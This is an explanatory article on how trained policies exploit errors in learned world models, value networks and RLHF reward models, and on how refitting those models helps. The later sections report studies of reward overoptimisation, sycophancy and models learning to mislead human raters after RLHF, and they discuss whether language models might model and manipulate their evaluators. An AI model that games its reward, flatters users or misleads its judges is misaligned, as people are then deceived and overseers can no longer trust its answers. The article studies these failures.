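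Real training only gets close to an equilibrium. Let ε_π be the return that the policy could still gain in the model, and let ε_M be the model's error on the policy's own data, at every time step. With rewards of at most R, the best policy's real return exceeds the current policy's by no more than

ε_π + 2γR√ε_M/(1 − γ)² + 2RD/(1 − γ)

The first term covers incomplete training in the model. The second limits how far the model overrates the current policy. Exploitation increases this error, and refitting on the policy's own data reduces it. The third limits how far the model underrates the best policy, and depends on D, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the distribution of the best policy's visits differs between reality and the model.

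Refitting on the current policy's data need not reduce D, because the data don't come from the best policy. In the maze, a policy that takes the 7-step route and a model that predicts each of those steps correctly are in equilibrium, even though a 4-step route exists. Rajeswaran and colleagues call D unavoidable when seeking the globally best policy, and note that model-free algorithms have a similar term. They suggest starting episodes from widely spread states to make the model accurate over a larger area.

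The bound is as loose as the simulation lemma. With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, even an ε_M of 0.0001 makes the second term 198, although no return can exceed 100. The bound is useful because it separates the error that the policy's own data can remove from the error that they can't.

### Four ways to play the game

Rajeswaran and colleagues compared four training schemes, which differ in how far each player moves per round.

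| Scheme | Policy in each round | Model in each round | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent ascent | Small step | Small step | Slow, with rapid fluctuations |
| Best response | Full optimisation | Full fit to one policy's data | No consistent progress |
| Policy as leader (PAL) | Small step | Full fit to the current policy's data | Stable and fastest |
| Model as leader (MAL) | Full optimisation | Gradual change, using all data so far | Stable, but slower than PAL |

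The last two schemes take their names from Stackelberg games. In each, the leader is the slower learner, like the actor in two-timescale theory. PAL collects data with the current policy, fits the model closely to that data, and then changes the policy a little. MAL trains the policy in the current model until it stops improving, collects data with that policy, and then trains the model for a few passes over all the data collected so far.

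The tests used four simulated tasks: a three-fingered claw turning an object, a four-legged robot turning to face a given direction, an arm reaching for a target, and a 24-joint hand repositioning a pen. Each scheme ran five times per task. Gradient descent ascent eventually reached a success rate near 100%, but much later than PAL and MAL, because it took only one policy step for each batch of real data. PAL and MAL improved with almost no setbacks. On OpenAI Gym tasks, PAL needed about half as much data as MBPO did in published results, and its rollouts were hundreds of steps long, while MBPO's were short. All four schemes used ensembles of models and rewarded some randomness in the policy, so the stability of PAL and MAL doesn't come from the order of updates alone.

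MAL is a counterexample to the rule that the policy must be the slower learner. In each round, its policy trains until it has found whatever the model overestimates most, which a slow policy is meant to prevent. MAL can tolerate this because the next batch of real data comes from that policy and exposes the error. Old data about the physics also stay correct, so a slowly changing model doesn't become outdated the way a slow critic would.

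Best response fails even though it optimises the policy fully, as MAL does, so the policy's speed can't explain the difference between them. Best response fits its model to a single policy's data, so the model can lose accuracy elsewhere. It also updates the policy and model simultaneously, so each new model has trained on data from the previous policy rather than the newest one. MAL keeps the old data and refits its model with data from the newest policy before policy training resumes. The comparison changes both features at once, so it doesn't show which matters more.

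Rajeswaran and colleagues then tested two changes halfway through training. When they altered the length of the forearm, PAL recovered faster because its model trained only on recent data and quickly lost the old dynamics. MAL's model was still training on stored data from before the change, which slowed its correction. When they instead moved the targets to a different region, MAL adapted faster because its model was accurate over a wider area and its policy could change a lot in one round.

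### Agents that learn from another agent's data

If the policy's own data matter so much, an agent that learns only from another agent's data should do worse, even when those data are plentiful. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, tested this on 31 tasks in robotics and simple video games. They used DreamerV3, which trains its policy entirely on rollouts in a learned model, and compared three agents:

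- The Active agent collects its own data for a million steps, as usual.
- The Passive agent learns from the Active agent's complete replay buffer from the start, and adds nothing to it.
- The Tandem agent trains on exactly the minibatches that the Active agent used, in the same order, and differs only in the random initial weights of its networks.

The Passive and Tandem agents did worse than the Active agents on many of the tasks, and the Tandem agents usually did worst. In a small maze where a ball had to roll to a goal, only the Active agent succeeded. The places on its final path appeared a median of 650 times in the buffer, compared with 54.5 for the Passive agent's path and 37 for the Tandem agent's. Two DDPG agents that shared a buffer had already shown the same pattern. A learned model's trouble with another agent's data may be more surprising, because its training targets don't change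 with the policy.

Chen and colleagues attribute the result to a lack of self-correction. Different initial weights produce a different policy, which leads the agent to different errors in its model. When the Active agent reaches such errors, it collects data there, and the next round of model training corrects them. The Passive and Tandem agents don't get this correction, so their policies keep training on the false predictions until they steer the agents into states missing from the buffer, where the predictions become even worse. At one point the Passive agent's model represented the ball as near the goal when it was far away. The critics of both agents also kept assigning high values to policies whose real returns were low.

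In one control experiment, the Tandem agent used the Active agent's model at every training step and trained only its policy separately. The loss of performance almost disappeared on the hopper but stayed large on a four-legged robot. So even a model corrected through one agent's experience can be unreliable for a second policy trained inside it, because the corrections cover the states the first policy visited.

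The Passive agent generally matched the Active agent when it could add its own experience at regular intervals, up to 10% of its data. A 10% increase in the amount of data is unlikely to explain this on its own. MAD-TD's success also depended on data about the current policy's actions.

Chen and colleagues also let the agent collect data only when its model's error was more than 1.35 times as high on its latest test episodes as on the stored ones. This matched the regular schedule with an average of 5.67% self-generated data. On the tasks shown, the share ranged from 0.5% for a version of Space Invaders to 9.8% for a robot arm picking up and placing an object. These percentages exclude the test episodes, four for every 5,000 steps, which also need the real environment.

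Data collected by exploration could partly replace the agent's own data. When the Active agent sought out states where its models disagreed, Passive agents trained on its data often did as well as it did, or better. But on hard tasks, much of this exploration had little to do with the task, and a mixture of task reward and exploration reward worked better. Training on expert data alone made matters worse, because it shows only a few ways to solve the task and almost nothing of what happens when something goes wrong.

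### A box that teleports into the robot's hand

Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, applied the same remedy to a humanoid robot that had to grasp a box by its flexible handle and lift it off a table. They trained the policy from scratch inside a 1.4-billion-parameter model that predicts what the robot's camera will show. They had first trained this model on 16.5 hours of play data, recorded on the real robot without a fixed task.

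The policy learned to exploit this model in at least two ways. In one, it moved the hand into a lifting pose and the box teleported into its grasp. In another, the hand stayed at a distance and the box slid towards it as if pulled by an "invisible force". Neither requires the robot to grasp the box, so a policy that relied on them would fail to lift it in reality.

Amigo and colleagues ran the exploiting policies on the real robot and fine-tuned the model on the recorded data. They did this seven times, adding 0.19 to 1.00 hours of data per round and 4.4 hours in total. Each time, they fine-tuned the model pretrained on the play data for 3,000 updates, using the play data and everything from the rounds so far. They also replaced the model's reward predictor with a new one, since a policy can exploit false rewards as well as false movements. In the rollouts they compare, the repaired model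 no longer shows the box teleporting or sliding by itself.

The final policy lifted the real box in 8 of 10 trials. A policy that imitated human demonstrations succeeded in 7, too small a difference to tell which is better. PPO, trained in the same model, succeeded in only 1, so an accurate model doesn't guarantee a good policy. All these scores were measured after the repairs, so they don't show how much the repairs contributed. The before-and-after rollouts are more direct evidence, but they cover only a few selected cases.

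Larger gains have appeared with vision-language-action models, which control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) began with a world model that was too optimistic because it had trained mostly on successful demonstrations. They ran the policy on a real robot arm in tasks such as stacking blocks, opening books, wiping a whiteboard, scooping snacks and drawing circles. They refitted the world model on the successes and failures, then trained the policy on its real successes and on simulated rollouts that a second model judged successful. The policy's success rate rose by 39.2 percentage points over the original policy.

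Only 11.6 of those points came from adding the simulated rollouts. The rest presumably came from training on the real ones, which would have helped even without a world model. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the model that judges success in the first round only, so a later policy could in principle exploit that model's errors even if the predicted movements were accurate.

The quality of the first model still matters when it is later refitted. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) used the *VLAW* procedure to compare a world model trained on expert demonstrations with one designed to follow the robot's actions more closely. Both runs started from the same policy and used the same amount of real interaction. On four real-robot tasks, the second model led to final success rates 12 to 24 percentage points higher. Each rate comes from 25 trials, so the difference is three to six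 successes per task. That would be weak evidence on any one task, but it is more convincing because the second model did better on all four.

### Repair without new trials

For some problems, nobody can let the policy fail in the real world. Bhamidipaty and colleagues give near-failure driving data and rare economic events as examples. Instead of running a real trial, their method, RENEW, shows a person two predicted rollouts and asks them to choose the more realistic one, relying on their sense of what is physically possible.

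When people compare rollouts, the question has to be which one is more realistic. If they were asked which does better at the task, they might choose one that passes through a wall because it reaches the goal sooner, and their choice would reinforce the model's error.

The choice trains the dynamics model directly. If ℓ(σ) is the log-probability that the model gives to a rollout σ, the model's probability that the person prefers σ₀ to σ₁ is

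1/(1 + e^(−(ℓ(σ₀) − ℓ(σ₁))))

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to the agent passing through the wall and 0.1 to the agent stopping at it. It then predicts a 10% chance that the person will prefer the rollout in which the agent stops. When the person prefers that rollout, training raises the probability of stopping and lowers the probability of passing through.

With RENEW, most questions are about states where the models in an ensemble disagree. On 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 answers to these questions raised the share of correctly predicted steps from 87.6% to 97.2%, while the same number of answers about random states raised it to 93.2%. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, 100,000 answers about random states increased the model's error by about 14%, while RENEW reduced it by about a third. Bhamidipaty and colleagues think the answers about random states overwrote predictions that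 had been correct.

A preference carries far less information than a recorded step. When training a model from scratch, the basic version of the method needed around a million answers to match the accuracy it got from 1,000 real steps. Those answers came from a program that knew the true dynamics, so they contained no human mistakes. The method chooses questions based on where the ensemble's members disagree, not on what the policy does, so an error that all the members share could remain for a policy to exploit.

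*Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the model to the policy without collecting new data. Its algorithm, ROMBRL, considers every model that fits the fixed dataset almost as well as the best one. While the policy trains to raise its return, the model moves within this set to lower it. If it's unclear from the data whether a wall has a gap, the model moves towards the version without one, and the policy no longer gets a high return for trying to go through the wall.

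In the game of Rajeswaran and colleagues, the second player tries to make the model accurate. In ROMBRL, the second player makes the model as unfavourable to the policy as the data allow. This removes the reward for exploiting an error but doesn't show whether the prediction was wrong, so the policy also gives up gaps that really exist. The guarantee holds only if the true dynamics are among the models considered. The policy is again the leader, and the theory requires it to learn much more slowly than the model.

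On nine simulated robot tasks, where 100 is roughly an expert's score, ROMBRL averaged 92.8 and MOBILE, a leading method that penalises uncertainty, averaged 95.9. With random noise of about 5% added to each movement, ROMBRL scored 93.4 and MOBILE 85.3. RAMBO, an earlier algorithm that also trains an unfavourable model but simply alternates between updating the model and updating the policy, scored 82.7 without noise and 66.0 with it. The noise tests measure how well a policy copes with disturbances, which is related to exploitation but distinct from it. In a separate test on one walking task, anticipating the model's response improved the policy only slightly unless the update also accounted for the limit on how far the model could move.

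### What refits cost

The most obvious drawback is that each error the policy exploits has to produce at least one disappointing trial before the data contain the correction, and someone has to reset the scene after each trial. A humanoid that reaches for a box and misses does little harm, but a car that drives at a gap that isn't there could cause a serious crash. PAL's small policy steps may make such failures milder than MAL's full optimisation does, but Rajeswaran and colleagues measured speed and stability in simulation, not damage.

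Refitting can also make a model forget. If it trains only on the newest policy's data, it can lose accuracy elsewhere, including in states that a later policy returns to. Guo and colleagues therefore mix the large original dataset into every refit, and Amigo and colleagues keep all their play data. But the more old data a refit includes, the less influence the new data have. The humanoid's last round added 0.43 hours of data, about 2% of the final 20.9 hours. Old data also make the refit worse if the world itself has changed, as they did when the simulated arm's forearm changed length.

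New errors can also appear after a refit. Once one error is corrected, the policy moves on to exploit another, and correcting a network's predictions in one place may change them elsewhere. *World-Gymnast* (2026), another system for training robots in a world model, therefore treats refitting as a continuing cycle, in which the model adapts to the states that each new policy visits. The main theorem of *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* implies that a refitted model that is still imperfect will almost always rank some pair of policies wrongly, so the cycle has no natural end. The errors that remain may be too small to matter, but the only direct way to find out is to run the newest policy in reality and compare its return with the prediction.

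## Does this happen when language models are trained?

This does happen when language models are trained, but mostly with reward models. Reinforcement learning may train a language model with two learned evaluators. A value network predicts how an unfinished response will turn out, and a reward model scores the finished response. A bad value network can ruin training even though the policy never follows its gradient. The policy does exploit errors in a reward model, and refitting the reward model reduces this exploitation but doesn't eliminate it.

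### The value network as a baseline

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the reward usually arrives only at the end. The standard algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), samples whole responses and makes each token more or less likely according to its advantage, an estimate of how much better the outcome was than expected. It also limits how much the policy can change in one update.

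The expectation comes from the value network, whose estimate for state s is V(s). Without discounting, the advantage of the token at step t is

Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …, where δₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

and λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, the intermediate estimates cancel, which leaves the final reward minus V(sₜ). The estimate is then only a baseline. An error in it makes updates noisier but doesn't bias them on average, because the baseline is the same whichever token the policy picks. The network also rates only states, so unlike DDPG's critic it gives the policy no slope to climb.

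Below λ = 1, the critic's estimates no longer cancel. At the common setting of 0.95, a reward 100 tokens away has a weight of about 0.6%, so an early token's advantage consists almost entirely of changes in the critic's estimates. PPO still reinforces only tokens that the policy sampled, but errors in those estimates may make it reinforce the wrong ones.

### What a bad start does

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) traced one such failure in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, where good answers need long written reasoning. With ordinary PPO, the responses soon became much shorter and the scores fell. The reward came from a program that checked only the final answer, so the model got no extra reward for writing less.

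The cause was the common shortcut of starting the value network as a copy of a reward model. A reward model is trained to score complete responses and tends to give incomplete ones low scores, so its estimates rise as a response gets longer. Suppose they rise steadily from −1 to 0 over 1,000 tokens. Each δ before the last is then about 0.001, and with λ = 0.95 an early token gets an advantage of about 0.02 whether the final answer is right or wrong. Tokens near the end get less of this bonus. Yuan and colleagues measured the same pattern and attribute the shorter responses to it.

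Their remedy, value pretraining, holds the policy fixed while the value network trains on the final rewards of the policy's own responses. After this pretraining the responses no longer collapsed, so the value network's error was largely temporary, but without pretraining the policy had changed before training could remove the error. They also set λ to 1 in the value network's targets, so that the network learns from the final reward without bootstrapping, and kept λ = 0.95 for the policy's advantages.

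*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) combined both changes with five others. The table shows the percentage of correct attempts on AIME, an American mathematics competition. The columns come from different experimental settings, so only comparisons within a column are fair.

| Version | Yuan and colleagues | VAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5.6 | 5 |
| Without value pretraining | – | 11 |
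| Without separate λ settings | 29.4 | 33 |
| Full method | 41.9 | 60 |
| Rival without a value network | 35.8 (GRPO) | 50 (DAPO) |

Value pretraining made the largest difference of VAPO's seven changes. The score of 29.4 is harder to interpret, because Yuan and colleagues report the same score for a run in which the policy also used λ = 1. It therefore seems to reflect the effect of noisier policy updates rather than a worse value network.

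Both teams gave the value network twice the policy's learning rate, and Yue and colleagues explain that the critic has to update faster to keep pace with the policy. But ordinary PPO used the same ratio and still failed. Neither team reports testing other ratios, so these results show that a good starting point helps, but not that any particular ratio does. More pretraining wasn't always better. After 100 steps of policy training, AIME scores were 20.6 with 50 steps of value pretraining, 30.1 with 100 and 25.1 with 150. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the drop at 150 reflects overfitting.

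### Critics that miss what happens within a response

In August 2026, *Start Classifying* (2026) listed value pretraining among the practical refinements of recent systems. But a critic that predicts well at the start of training may still predict poorly later. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) estimated the true value of a partial response by having the policy finish it many times and averaging the rewards. Throughout the training of a 4-billion-parameter model, these values could change sharply within a response while the critic's predictions stayed comparatively flat. *TPPO* (2026) gives examples in which the critic predicted a rise where the value fell, or the reverse.

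A value function V that stays flat probably does less harm than one that changes in the wrong direction. If V barely changes, every δ except the last is near zero, and a token's advantage depends mainly on the final result and the token's distance from the end. If V changes in the wrong direction, the policy can get credit for a step that made success less likely.

Slower policy updates would help only if the critic's errors come from lagging behind the policy. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) attributes them to the limits of a network that must produce a number in a single forward pass, so its critic reasons in words before giving an estimate. If that is right, much of the error would persist even if the critic had time to catch up.

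Many developers avoid the problem by dropping the value network. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. If 4 of 16 responses are correct, and correct responses earn 1 point and wrong ones 0, the average is 0.25. Every token in a correct response then gets an advantage of 0.75, and every token in a wrong one gets −0.25, before any rescaling. The average comes from the current policy's own responses, so there is no learned critic to lag behind the policy. However, useful and useless steps in the same response get equal credit, and GRPO doesn't correct errors in the reward itself.

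### A frozen reward model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the policy is trained to raise the reward model's score. Because the score serves as the reward rather than as a baseline, its errors don't cancel. PPO makes highly scored responses more likely, which moves the policy towards responses that the reward model overrates.

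Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect with a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, and could then compare the learned score with the "true" one throughout training. The learned score kept rising, while the true score rose, peaked and fell. They measured the policy's distance from its starting point as d, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The true score followed

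d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the reward model and its data. If α were three times β, the true score would peak at d ≈ 7.4 and be back at zero by d ≈ 20.

Slowing the policy doesn't help here, because a frozen reward model never catches up. When Gao and colleagues penalised the policy for moving away from its starting point, the penalty had the same effect as stopping early, and the true score at a given distance from that point stayed the same. Training the reward model for four passes over the same comparisons gave no better true scores than one pass, but four times as much data improved them substantially.

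How far can a policy safely move for a given amount of data? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat the problem as choosing among responses whose true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain in true reward cannot exceed

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With p = 0.01, 100,000 comparisons support a divergence of about 7.6, and a million support about 9.9. Ten times the data therefore raises the ceiling on the gain by only 14%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge, a curve of this form fitted the results closely.

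The theorem assumes that whoever picks the pairs for comparison knows nothing about their rewards. It therefore doesn't cover refits, which use pairs written by a policy that has already improved through earlier comparisons.

### What each refit changes

Gao and colleagues also worked out what their formula implies for refits. If the policy covers the same total distance in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the predicted true score rises by

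βd log k

This prediction assumes that α and β stay the same and that distances can be added across stages. Under these assumptions, refits reduce the damage that β measures, which Gao and colleagues attribute mainly to responses unlike the reward model's training data. Refits do not change the part of α that reflects noise in the reward model. In the example above, at d = 20, four stages would raise the score from zero to almost four times the single-stage peak, which is surely optimistic.

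Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four full rounds of RLHF with small models. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions, a larger reward model labelled pairs of answers in place of people, and a new reward model was trained on the labels. The policy then trained for 6,000 steps. In the first round, the true score collapsed below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. When each round restarted from the original policy, the true score stayed positive by the fourth round, even at high divergence. The gap between learned and true scores had narrowed, but most methods gained little after the third round, and every method still overoptimised to some extent.

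Three design choices affected the results to different degrees:

- **Data.** Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. A sample from all rounds, no larger than a single round's data, did only slightly better than the newest round alone, so most of the advantage probably came from having more data.
- **Reward model.** Averaging the scores or weights of successive reward models brought no clear gain over using the latest one. With larger reward models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest came close to pooling the data.
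- **Starting policy.** Restarting each round from the original policy was the most robust choice. When training continued from the previous round's policy, the average true score did not exceed zero in the third or fourth round.

Damage to a policy can last after the error that caused it is gone, as happened with the policy that continued from round to round. Wolf and colleagues attribute its failure to a loss of randomness, which left its responses too similar for it to find better ones. Starting from a blend of earlier policies helped on average but did not fix the worst runs.

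Continuing from the latest policy can work if the refits come often enough. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compares several schedules on a 9-billion-parameter model, with a larger model simulating human choices. One schedule collected all the comparisons before training the reward model and then the policy. Another retrained both from scratch on all the data so far after every 25,600 comparisons. A third updated both after every 64 comparisons without restarting. The schedules with refits did much better than the one without, and according to the paper, the benefit grows as the time between refits shrinks. With fresh data and the added step of choosing comparisons on which the reward estimates disagreed, a version of the third schedule needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match 200,000 collected in advance.

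Refitting the reward model frequently was not enough to keep training stable. Earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive number to the signal that reinforces each response. This changes the policy's update, not the reward model, so stale reward estimates were probably not the only cause of the collapse.

Most of these experiments gave the reward model new judgements to learn from. Some recent methods adapt it with fewer resources. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives it information from the policy and makes small updates during training, and *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) improves it using groups of the policy's current responses. Such updates may help a reward model follow the policy, but without new judgements they add no evidence about what people prefer.

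### When refits reinforce the error

Refitting the reward model can make the problem worse. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) studies a policy that chooses the data for the next refit without accounting for how its choice will affect the reward model. Zheng and colleagues designed their Stackelberg actor-critic to correct a similar omission.

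In a simulation with a known true reward, the policy first moved towards the best answer and then drifted away, even though the reward model was refitted every round on a buffer of 50 recent samples. This drift was particularly likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true reward. A larger reward model improved the outcome substantially, which means that much of the problem was lasting error in the reward model.

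The correction estimates how the next refit would change a response's score. In its simplest practical form, it uses the last refit to reduce the policy's incentive to produce responses whose scores have just fallen. On a 1-billion-parameter language model, the corrected version won 242 comparisons against ordinary training and lost 201, with 374 ties. A version with direct access to the simulated judge's preferences won 440 and lost 256. These comparisons show that the correction helped, but not that ordinary training had collapsed.

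### Errors in the human judgements

All the refits so far assume that the judge is right. In most of the experiments, the judge was another model whose choices were defined as the truth. Gao and colleagues point out that this leaves out another source of overoptimisation, the mismatch between what people choose and what they want.

Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, is one example. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the ideal case where the reward model has unlimited data and the policy optimises it exactly. Sycophancy can still increase, because the preferences themselves favour agreement. Asking more people may not help. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that shared working conditions can bias many raters in the same direction, which checks for disagreement between raters would miss.

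Training can also make human judgements less reliable. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), people judged a model's answers to questions before and after RLHF. Their error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% when the reward model was trained for the task, and from 40.8% to 48.2% when it was a general one. If the same people then labelled data to refit the reward model, they would approve many of the convincing wrong answers, and the new reward model would learn to do the same. When a hopper falls, the fall corrects its critic regardless of what anyone thinks of the jump, but human feedback has no such correction unless somebody checks the answer in another way.

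### What exploitation shows about a policy's aims

When a policy exploits its reward model, the training procedure is a simpler explanation than a desire for a high score. In the earlier example with reward −a², the policy was a single number that contained no representation of the critic, yet training still moved it toward actions the critic overrated.

Besides reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues tested best-of-n sampling, in which an unchanged policy writes n responses and the response with the highest reward model score is selected. The true score could again fall as the learned score rose. Because the policy and any aims it had stayed the same, the exploitation came from the selection.

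Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that reward shapes a policy during training without necessarily becoming its goal. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it would reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. A model that writes flattering answers because training reinforced them may not meet this definition. Turner later limited this argument to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO.

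Some people consider that scope too narrow. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* reports an objection by the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The objection is strongest for planners. A planner such as *Dream-MPC* searches for high estimated reward each time it acts, so replacing its critic could change its choices at once. A trained PPO policy no longer uses its reward model or value network, so replacing either would not change its behavior until someone trained it again.

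A planner can exploit its critic without trying to deceive it. The planner may not represent the difference between the critic's estimates and the truth.

Turner's follow-up, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, applies the distinction to language models that cheat on tests. It separates finding an unintended way to satisfy a test from seeking the reward signal for its own sake. One commenter doubted that this distinction is natural, since a single case can seem to fit both.

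Language models also complicate the argument because, unlike a hopper's policy, they are trained on text about raters, tests and rewards before reinforcement learning begins. A language model could therefore represent its evaluator and choose outputs it predicts the evaluator will approve. Gao and colleagues thought their own models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, but expected that later systems might be able to. The convincing wrong answers in the 2024 experiment could have arisen because training reinforced a persuasive style or because the model learned to predict what its judges would believe.
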